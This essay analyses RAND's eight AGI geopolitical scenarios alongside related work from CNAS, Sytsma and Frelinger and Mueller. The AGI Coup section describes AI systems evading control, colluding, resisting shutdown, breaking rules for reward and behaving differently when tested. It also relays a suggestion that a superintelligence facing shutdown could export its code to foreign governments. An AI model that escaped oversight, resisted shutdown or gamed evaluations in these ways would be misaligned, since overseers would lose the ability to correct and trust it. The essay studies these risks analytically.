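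Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, offered a different account in 2026, arguing that a country's social strengths decide how well it does with AI. In *The Societal Foundations of National Competitiveness* (2022), he had identified seven such strengths, including shared opportunity, effective institutions, pluralism and a willingness to learn and adapt. His account agrees with part of the vignette, in which distrust and inequality do the United States more harm than any Chinese invention. But it implies that a democracy could avoid those failures by sharing the gains from AI and keeping its institutions effective, while an autocracy would lack the pluralism that helps a society correct its mistakes.

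Rendall and colleagues note that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States, so the advantage would not necessarily belong to China. If AGI makes surveillance and repression easier, a government that controls it directly, as Washington does in RAND's "New '90s" scenario, could use it against its own citizens. RAND counts that scenario as a success for the United States but doesn't address whether the country would remain a democracy.

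### The AGI Coup

In the seventh scenario, a coalition run by AGI, rather than any government, becomes the world's dominant power. AI companies race to build AGI and use it to design chips, write software and speed up AI research. Armed forces rely on it for increasingly critical tasks, and anyone who moves cautiously falls behind. The systems evade human control, begin to coordinate to pursue their own goals, and become so essential that people can't turn them off.

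This depends on four assumptions:

1. AI systems acquire goals that their developers did not intend and that conflict with human interests.
2. Human oversight and technical safeguards fail to stop them.
3. The systems can and do collude.
4. Their joint effort is enough to overthrow governments.

Pavel and colleagues give thinner evidence for the scenario's later assumptions. They cite experiments in which AI systems learned the wrong goals, and theoretical work suggesting that many kinds of agent would seek power. On oversight, they point to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, which is more common when decisions are rushed or hard to check. They also note that some companies plan to have AI help design and supervise more advanced AI, so early errors could compound. They describe collusion as an open area of research and say the scenario assumes more of it than experiments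 have shown. They call the fourth assumption "difficult to assess" and don't try to explain how a coup would happen.

RAND also mentions a quieter route, in which people hand authority to AGI to gain efficiency and misaligned systems exploit it. RAND calls this "highly speculative", but it may be the more plausible of the two routes because it requires neither collusion nor force.

Evidence for the first two assumptions has grown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, lists loss of control among the risks from malfunctioning AI. Early in the year, it judged that existing systems could not cause this but were improving in relevant ways. Since then, companies have disclosed several cases of AI systems hacking on their own. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of one such incident, involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, as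 evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. They add that leading models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes adjust their behavior. Good test results are therefore less reassuring than they used to be.

An AI that breaks a rule to complete a task is very different from one that plans to take power. Experts disagree about how likely that second kind of AI is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

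RAND's classification is again odd, because it places the AGI Coup among scenarios in which one actor leads, but the vignette describes a few companies and several states racing one another. Only the coalition of AGIs becomes dominant, and only at the end. The difference matters because competition makes the developers careless, and a single developer with no close rival could slow down. But collusion among AGIs might be easier with one developer, since many copies of the same model would probably share the same goals, while systems from rival companies would first have to find goals in common.

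Rivalry between states could also help an AI escape. Rendall and colleagues repeat researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that a superintelligence facing shutdown could send its code to foreign governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. A government that had fallen far behind might accept.

### Mushroom Cloud Computing

In the eighth scenario, China sees the American lead growing and expects to become permanently weaker. US chip controls are hurting its economy, and its leaders worry about losing power. These fears lead them to consider radical action, perhaps including a threat to take Taiwan by force.

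RAND labels the scenario "war" and puts it in the column where AGI development halts, but the vignette ends without a war starting or anyone stopping work on AGI. A war over Taiwan could damage the island's chip factories and slow AI development everywhere. It wouldn't shut down data centers that already had their chips, though, and governments at war might spend more on AI. The United States, for example, set up the Manhattan Project the year after Pearl Harbor and had an atomic bomb within three years.

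Pearl Harbor is also the main analogy that Pavel and colleagues use. In 1941, Japan faced American sanctions, including an oil embargo, and chose war over decline. China's motive for invading Taiwan would be similar, with chips in place of oil. But Japan could hope to use the oil fields it seized in Southeast Asia, whereas Taiwan's factories depend on foreign machines, materials and expertise, so an invader would be more likely to deprive the United States of chips than to gain a working supply. Pavel and colleagues point out that China, unlike Japan in 1941, has nuclear weapons and close ties to the world economy. They say both could restrain it unless its leaders thought AGI would decide the country's long-term power.

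The paper's other two precedents, the 2003 invasion of Iraq and Stuxnet, fit the scenario less well. The United States invaded Iraq to stop weapons programs that turned out not to be active. This supports the paper's point that mistaken perceptions can cause wars, but in Iraq a superpower attacked a much weaker country, while in the scenario the country that is behind attacks the leader. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges. It is better evidence for sabotage as an alternative to war, though Iran continued enriching uranium afterward.

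Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, and governments have held back from attacking even countries that were only close to getting them. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test and decided against it. Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that one nuclear power would attack another over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, strikes or cyberattacks might not destroy a rival's program, and running a data center looks harmless compared with deploying missiles.

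RAND doesn't rule out a war over AGI. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. AI is also much harder to count than missiles or planes, so each side could overestimate its own strength and expect to win.

Another danger is that AI could leave a country unable to retaliate, by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by making missile defense far more effective. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). As Rendall and colleagues summarize the chapter, countries could defeat such attempts with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. But a country that merely feared losing its deterrent might be quicker to fire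 in a crisis.

### How a race connects these scenarios

Rendall and colleagues use "triple risk" in their paper's title to mean that a country racing to superintelligence may lose to a rival, start a war, or lose control of the technology. RAND puts versions of these outcomes in separate scenarios, but Rendall and colleagues argue that the same race makes all three more likely.

Racing to build AGI can lead to loss of control in several ways. Developers in a hurry have less time for alignment and move people and money away from safety research. Secrecy keeps outsiders from examining the risks, and distrust prevents rivals from sharing what they learn about safety. Even if most developers are careful, the least cautious one may determine the outcome. Officials who fear losing to a rival might also accept a substantial risk of disaster, as some Americans did in the Cold War when they said they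 would rather be dead than Red.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race to build AGI because a comfortable lead would let it slow down at the critical moment and spend the extra time on alignment. He argued that it could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The outcome he describes is close to the New '90s scenario. His argument answers the objection that racing leaves no time for safety, provided that the leader does slow down.

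Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would not launch a preventive war before the United States reached superintelligence. The objection is strongest when the lead is large. A lead of two years would leave far more time for safety research than a lead of a few weeks, reducing the danger of an AGI Coup, but it would also give Beijing much more to fear and so could increase the danger of war.

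It is unclear how frightened Beijing is now. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and note that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. They also take the sale of H200 chips to China as a sign that Washington is not consistently racing. This evidence is limited, because a secret Chinese program could look much the same from outside. But if they are right, China has not yet reached the state of mind that the eighth scenario describes. Tighter chip controls, such as the November rule on remote access, could preserve the American lead but also bring China closer to that state of mind.

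## Do the report's main claim and policy advice follow from its scenarios?

Pavel and colleagues conclude that the degree of centralization is "perhaps the most crucial factor" in how AGI turns out. They argue that when one actor leads, established powers with large resources benefit. When many actors can build AGI, more of them gain power, but dangerous systems are also more likely to spread. They add that governments may be able to change how centralized development is through export controls, the allocation of research money, and international rules. The claim is useful to planners because governments may have this influence.

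They name five other factors that recur across the scenarios:

- **US-China competition.** If cooperation fails, tensions rise and could lead to a new cold war or a real one.
- **Relations between government and industry.** Neither states nor companies can govern AGI alone.
- **Capacity for international governance.** This depends on trust between major powers, a shared view of the threat, and institutions that can check compliance.
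- **Alignment.** Failure here could ruin an otherwise favorable situation.
- **Economic and social disruption.** AGI may weaken countries that can't adapt to rapid automation and manipulated information.

The evidence for some of these points is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Pavel and colleagues write that experts "consistently emphasized" the need for governments and companies to work together, but in their appendix they attribute the idea of a partnership to "several interviewees" and report that experts were divided on whether it was possible. They also cite the Multilateral Coalition of Democracies scenario as an example of trust between major powers. The United States and Europe do trust each other in that scenario, but they use their common rules partly to keep chips from China.

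### Does centralization decide the outcome?

RAND's researchers designed the grid so that each of the four outcomes appears once in the decentralized row and once in the centralized row. Knowing the row therefore doesn't help predict the outcome. This doesn't prove that centralization is unimportant, since the grid would look the same whether it mattered a lot or very little. If anything, the researchers' ability to write a story for every cell suggests that centralization doesn't settle the outcome by itself.

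To show that centralization matters most, Pavel and colleagues would need at least rough probabilities. Suppose centralizing development raised the United States' chance of gaining power by 20 percentage points, from 30 percent to 50 percent. If solving alignment raised the same chance from 10 percent to 60 percent, alignment would matter more. Pavel and colleagues give no such estimates, so they have no basis for ranking the six factors.

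The vignettes do more to illustrate factors other than centralization. Starting from the New '90s, a failure of alignment could lead to the AGI Coup, and a Chinese decision to use force could lead to Mushroom Cloud Computing. Neither change requires development to become less centralized. Centralization in the New '90s is itself partly a result of AI favoring attackers, which leads the government to take control. Export controls both centralize development and weaken China directly, so if the United States gained power after imposing them, it would be hard to say how much of the gain came from centralization.

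The report anticipates part of this objection, saying that the two axes influence each other and that the scenarios illustrate possible worlds rather than predict them. Its better evidence is the interviews, in which experts regularly described centralization as critical, though not the only thing that mattered. But the interviewers had already brought up centralization, both in the futures they described and in their question about a government takeover, so the experts' agreement is weaker evidence than if the experts had raised the subject themselves.

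Many of the experts also made a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion. They thought that a world with few AGI systems might be easier to govern, and that a world with many would give untrustworthy people more chances to use them. Simple arithmetic supports this. If each developer independently has a 2 percent chance per year of letting a dangerous model escape or be stolen, the chance of at least one such failure in a year is about 6 percent with three developers and 45 percent with thirty. But this doesn't show whether the United States or China would gain power. Some interviewees also worried that concentrating AGI in a few states or companies would threaten democracy. So centralization probably affects which dangers governments face, but the scenarios don't show that it determines which country gains power.

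### From AGI to national power

The grid also omits the possibility that a country could build AGI and gain little from it. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says that to gain much, a country would have to apply AGI to specific valuable tasks, and do so more cheaply than it could by other means. Sometimes this might not be possible. For example, a government might have an AGI capable of brilliant science but lack the laboratories to test its ideas.

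CNAS proposes five mechanisms by which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

1. faster economic growth and greater productive capacity;
2. greater influence over the information that people around the world see;
3. new kinds of military power;
4. AI systems that are misaligned or out of control on a large scale;
5. knock-on effects in politics.

A country could gain through some of these while losing through others. In RAND's Authoritarian Advantage scenario, for instance, AGI brings the United States unemployment and unrest, but it could also strengthen the country's armed forces. The grid has one column for the net result and gives no method for combining these gains and losses.

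CNAS also divides the future into phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, only one has it, or both do. These phases could follow one another, whereas RAND's scenarios are mostly end states. The New '90s scenario might last only until China built its own AGI, and then turn into Cold War 2. CNAS warns that the phases could blur if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe its arrival. Governments might then disagree about which phase they were in, and a country could act because it wrongly believed a rival had made a breakthrough.

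### When does a lead last?

Economic growth is probably the easiest of the five mechanisms to model. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, another RAND report, Sytsma (2026) asks when a temporary lead in AGI becomes one that a follower can't close. The model tracks the gaps between two blocs in the quality of their AI, how widely they deploy it, and how much hardware they have to run it. Some versions also include a gap in other capital, such as factories.

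These gaps can widen one another. Better AI encourages wider deployment, deployment provides experience that improves the AI, and the resulting income pays for more hardware. The gaps can also close, for example when the follower copies the leader's technology or the leader runs out of new places to use it.

In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly. Once the initial head start has faded, two equations describe the yearly changes:

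change in technology gap = β × (deployment gap) − a × (technology gap)

change in deployment gap = ρ × (technology gap) − b × (deployment gap)

Here β measures how much deployment improves technology, and ρ measures how much better technology increases deployment. The two gaps would shrink on their own at rates a and b. If both rates are positive, the gaps close when a × b is greater than β × ρ and widen when it is smaller.

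For example, suppose a and b are both 0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is only 0.01 and the follower catches up. If β and ρ are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the leader pulls away, even though its technology spreads as fast as before. If the technology then spread much faster, raising a to 0.5, a × b would be 0.10 and the gaps would close again. Centralization corresponds to a low value of a, insofar as it means that technology spreads slowly, but its effect in this model depends on the other three numbers.

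The leader can also pull away if its AI speeds up the development of better AI, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion. The technology gap then widens on its own, so a is negative. Third, a chip shortage can protect the leader's position even though it slows the leader's deployment of AI, because the leader can use its higher income to buy chips and build data centers that the follower can't afford.

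Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values and head starts of 3 to 24 months. The follower eventually caught up in about 20 percent of runs. In 39 to 62 percent, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the leader became 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years. In the remaining runs, the gap was still growing after 20 years, but the leader was only about 30 percent richer on average. Longer head starts made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the follower caught up.

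These percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on how Sytsma sampled the parameter a. Sytsma drew it evenly from a range in which five-eighths of the values are negative, which built an intelligence explosion into about 2,500 runs. Of the 2,024 runs that ended in a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had an intelligence explosion. Only 82 of the roughly 1,500 runs without one, between 5 and 6 percent, reached that gap. Someone who doubts that AI will greatly accelerate its own development should therefore expect extreme dominance to be rare, if the model's other assumptions hold.

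Some of those assumptions favor the leader, namely that AGI can replace human workers completely, that companies can deploy it reliably, and that it never escapes control. Sytsma also takes no position on whether economic dominance would become political or military dominance. Even so, the model helps with a question that Pavel and colleagues leave open, whether a fast follower could get most of the benefits of AGI. The follower's prospects depend less on how many months it is behind than on whether an early lead helps the leader pull further ahead.

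### Three pieces of advice

Early in their paper, Pavel and colleagues say that they don't offer specific policy recommendations. Their conclusion nonetheless gives policymakers three "implications", which it also describes as "specific potential actions":

1. Invest in keeping the US lead in AI research, development and talent recruitment.
2. Build resilient alliances around shared principles for governing AGI.
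3. Develop robust safety and alignment protocols.

None of these recommendations comes with a budget, a law or an agency to carry it out. None says whether governments should make AGI development more or less centralized, although the authors consider this the most important factor and one that policy can change. The scenarios don't provide a clear answer, because the United States gains power in two of them, one with centralized development and one with decentralized development.

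The report justifies the first implication on the grounds that American leadership supports "multiple favorable scenarios". This is a weak test, since a policy that contributes to several successes could also contribute to several disasters. The table shows ratings for all three implications in all eight scenarios. The ratings come from an independent reading of the vignettes, not from RAND. "Helps" means that the policy would probably leave the United States stronger or safer if the world were heading toward that scenario.

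| Scenario | US leadership | Alliances | Safety and alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Multilateral Coalition** | Helps: the scenario depends on it | Helps: chip controls need allies | Helps: people must be able to rely on AGI |
| **2. Cold War 2** | Mixed: could restore an edge but speeds up the race | Helps: fewer countries depend on Chinese AI | Helps: fewer malfunctions in a crisis |
| **3. The Wild Frontier** | Little effect: others soon have similar models | Little effect: many dangerous actors belong to no alliance | Little effect: reckless developers ignore the rules |
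| **4. The Corked Bottle** | Harms: gives China more reason to cheat | Helps: allies can keep chips from third parties | Helps: makes another disaster less likely |
| **5. The New '90s** | Helps: the scenario depends on it | Little effect: the United States is largely self-reliant | Helps: the government must be able to control AGI |
| **6. Authoritarian Advantage** | Little effect: the main problems are adoption and unrest | Helps: slows the loss of American influence | Little effect: misalignment isn't the problem |
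| **7. The AGI Coup** | Harms, unless the leader uses its lead to slow down | Helps: common rules could restrain careless companies | Helps: addresses the cause directly |
| **8. Mushroom Cloud Computing** | Harms: China fears the growing lead | Mixed: may deter an attack but tightens chip controls | Little effect: the danger is fear of decline |

Of the report's recommendations, safety and alignment measures have the strongest support from its scenarios. They help in five and do no clear harm in any, though they could slow development in a close race. Pavel and colleagues write that such protocols "may be necessary regardless" of the geopolitical path. That seems right, but it doesn't mean the protocols would be sufficient, since they expect some developers in the Wild Frontier scenario to ignore safety measures altogether.

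The case for alliances is weaker than the report suggests. It calls alliances crucial for scenarios in which US interests are protected, but AGI empowers the United States in only two scenarios, and in one of them, the New '90s, the country relies far less on others. Alliances are worth having mainly because nobody can know in advance that the United States will be so self-sufficient.

The three implications would also do little to address the domestic troubles in the Authoritarian Advantage scenario, even though economic disruption is one of the paper's six factors. Research funding won't give displaced workers an income. CNAS, by contrast, recommends programs to cushion AGI's effects on society and efforts to offer other countries AI that is compatible with democracy.

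### The cost of being ahead

The most serious conflict is between American leadership and peace. Both favorable scenarios require an American lead, but that lead is also what frightens China in Mushroom Cloud Computing. The same US policy could therefore result in either the New '90s or war, depending on how Beijing reacted.

In discussing the eighth scenario, Pavel and colleagues write that policymakers must balance technological competition with strategic stability. But they leave this advice out of their three implications, where they call maintaining the lead a "foundational strategy".

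The importance of the omission depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose an extra effort to widen the lead raised the chance of the New '90s by 10 percentage points and the chance of a war by 1 point. The effort would be worthwhile only if the war were less than ten times as bad as the New '90s would be good. Most people would probably say that a nuclear war would be at least ten times as bad, though a limited crisis over Taiwan might not be.

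Sytsma's results give a follower another reason to act early. In one experiment, the follower responded only after the leader had become five times richer. A medium-strength package of limits on the leader's chips and hardware expansion prevented a hundredfold gap in about two-thirds of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6 percent of those with one. Acting earlier worked better. Sytsma doesn't recommend that any country act this way, and the model doesn't include war. Still, a Chinese official who believed that American AI was about to start improving itself rapidly could conclude that waiting was the worst option.

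The same fear could arise in Washington if China were ahead. CNAS recommends that American officials rehearse an intervention against a Chinese AGI program to explore when and how they might step in. It also advises preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, which makes sense only if a follower can still benefit. But CNAS also wants diplomatic channels with China, and argues that policymakers will have to manage the tension between rivalry and coordination because they can't eliminate it.

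In Perry World House's collection on the AGI race, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could increase strategic stability rather than make conflict more likely. This might be true if uncertainty about who will win is more dangerous than one side winning. It seems less likely if the loser considers the winner's lead permanent.

RAND has since published a strategy that puts avoiding disaster first, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). Frelinger and Mueller argue that an all-out race, driven by the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, is a serious danger to the United States. They propose making the AI industry and its infrastructure more resilient and developing ways to counter adversaries' AI-enabled weapons. Their goal is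 to leave American leaders with as many options as possible, whatever course AGI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

The report's policy advice draws on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Missile submarines, for example, made a surprise attack much less attractive because the victim could still retaliate. Similarly, if American AI could survive sabotage or the loss of some data centers, China would gain less by attacking it. The parallel is imperfect, since surviving data centers would also preserve the lead that China feared, and China might see some defenses against AI-enabled weapons as an attempt to weaken its nuclear deterrent.

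The Rideout strategy fits RAND's eight scenarios better than a general commitment to leadership does. Resilience would be useful in the Wild Frontier, where attacks come from many directions, as well as in Cold War 2 and Mushroom Cloud Computing. Emphasizing resilience also fits Jackson's argument that countries which manage accidents and disruption well can gain more from AI in the long run. But the strategy depends on a country being able to recover if it comes second. If an intelligence explosion produced the enormous gaps between rivals found in Sytsma's simulations, a country could survive every crisis and still end up at its rival's mercy. Frelinger and Mueller also don't seek to restrict the pace of development, so under their strategy companies would still race toward the AGI Coup with as little time for alignment as before.
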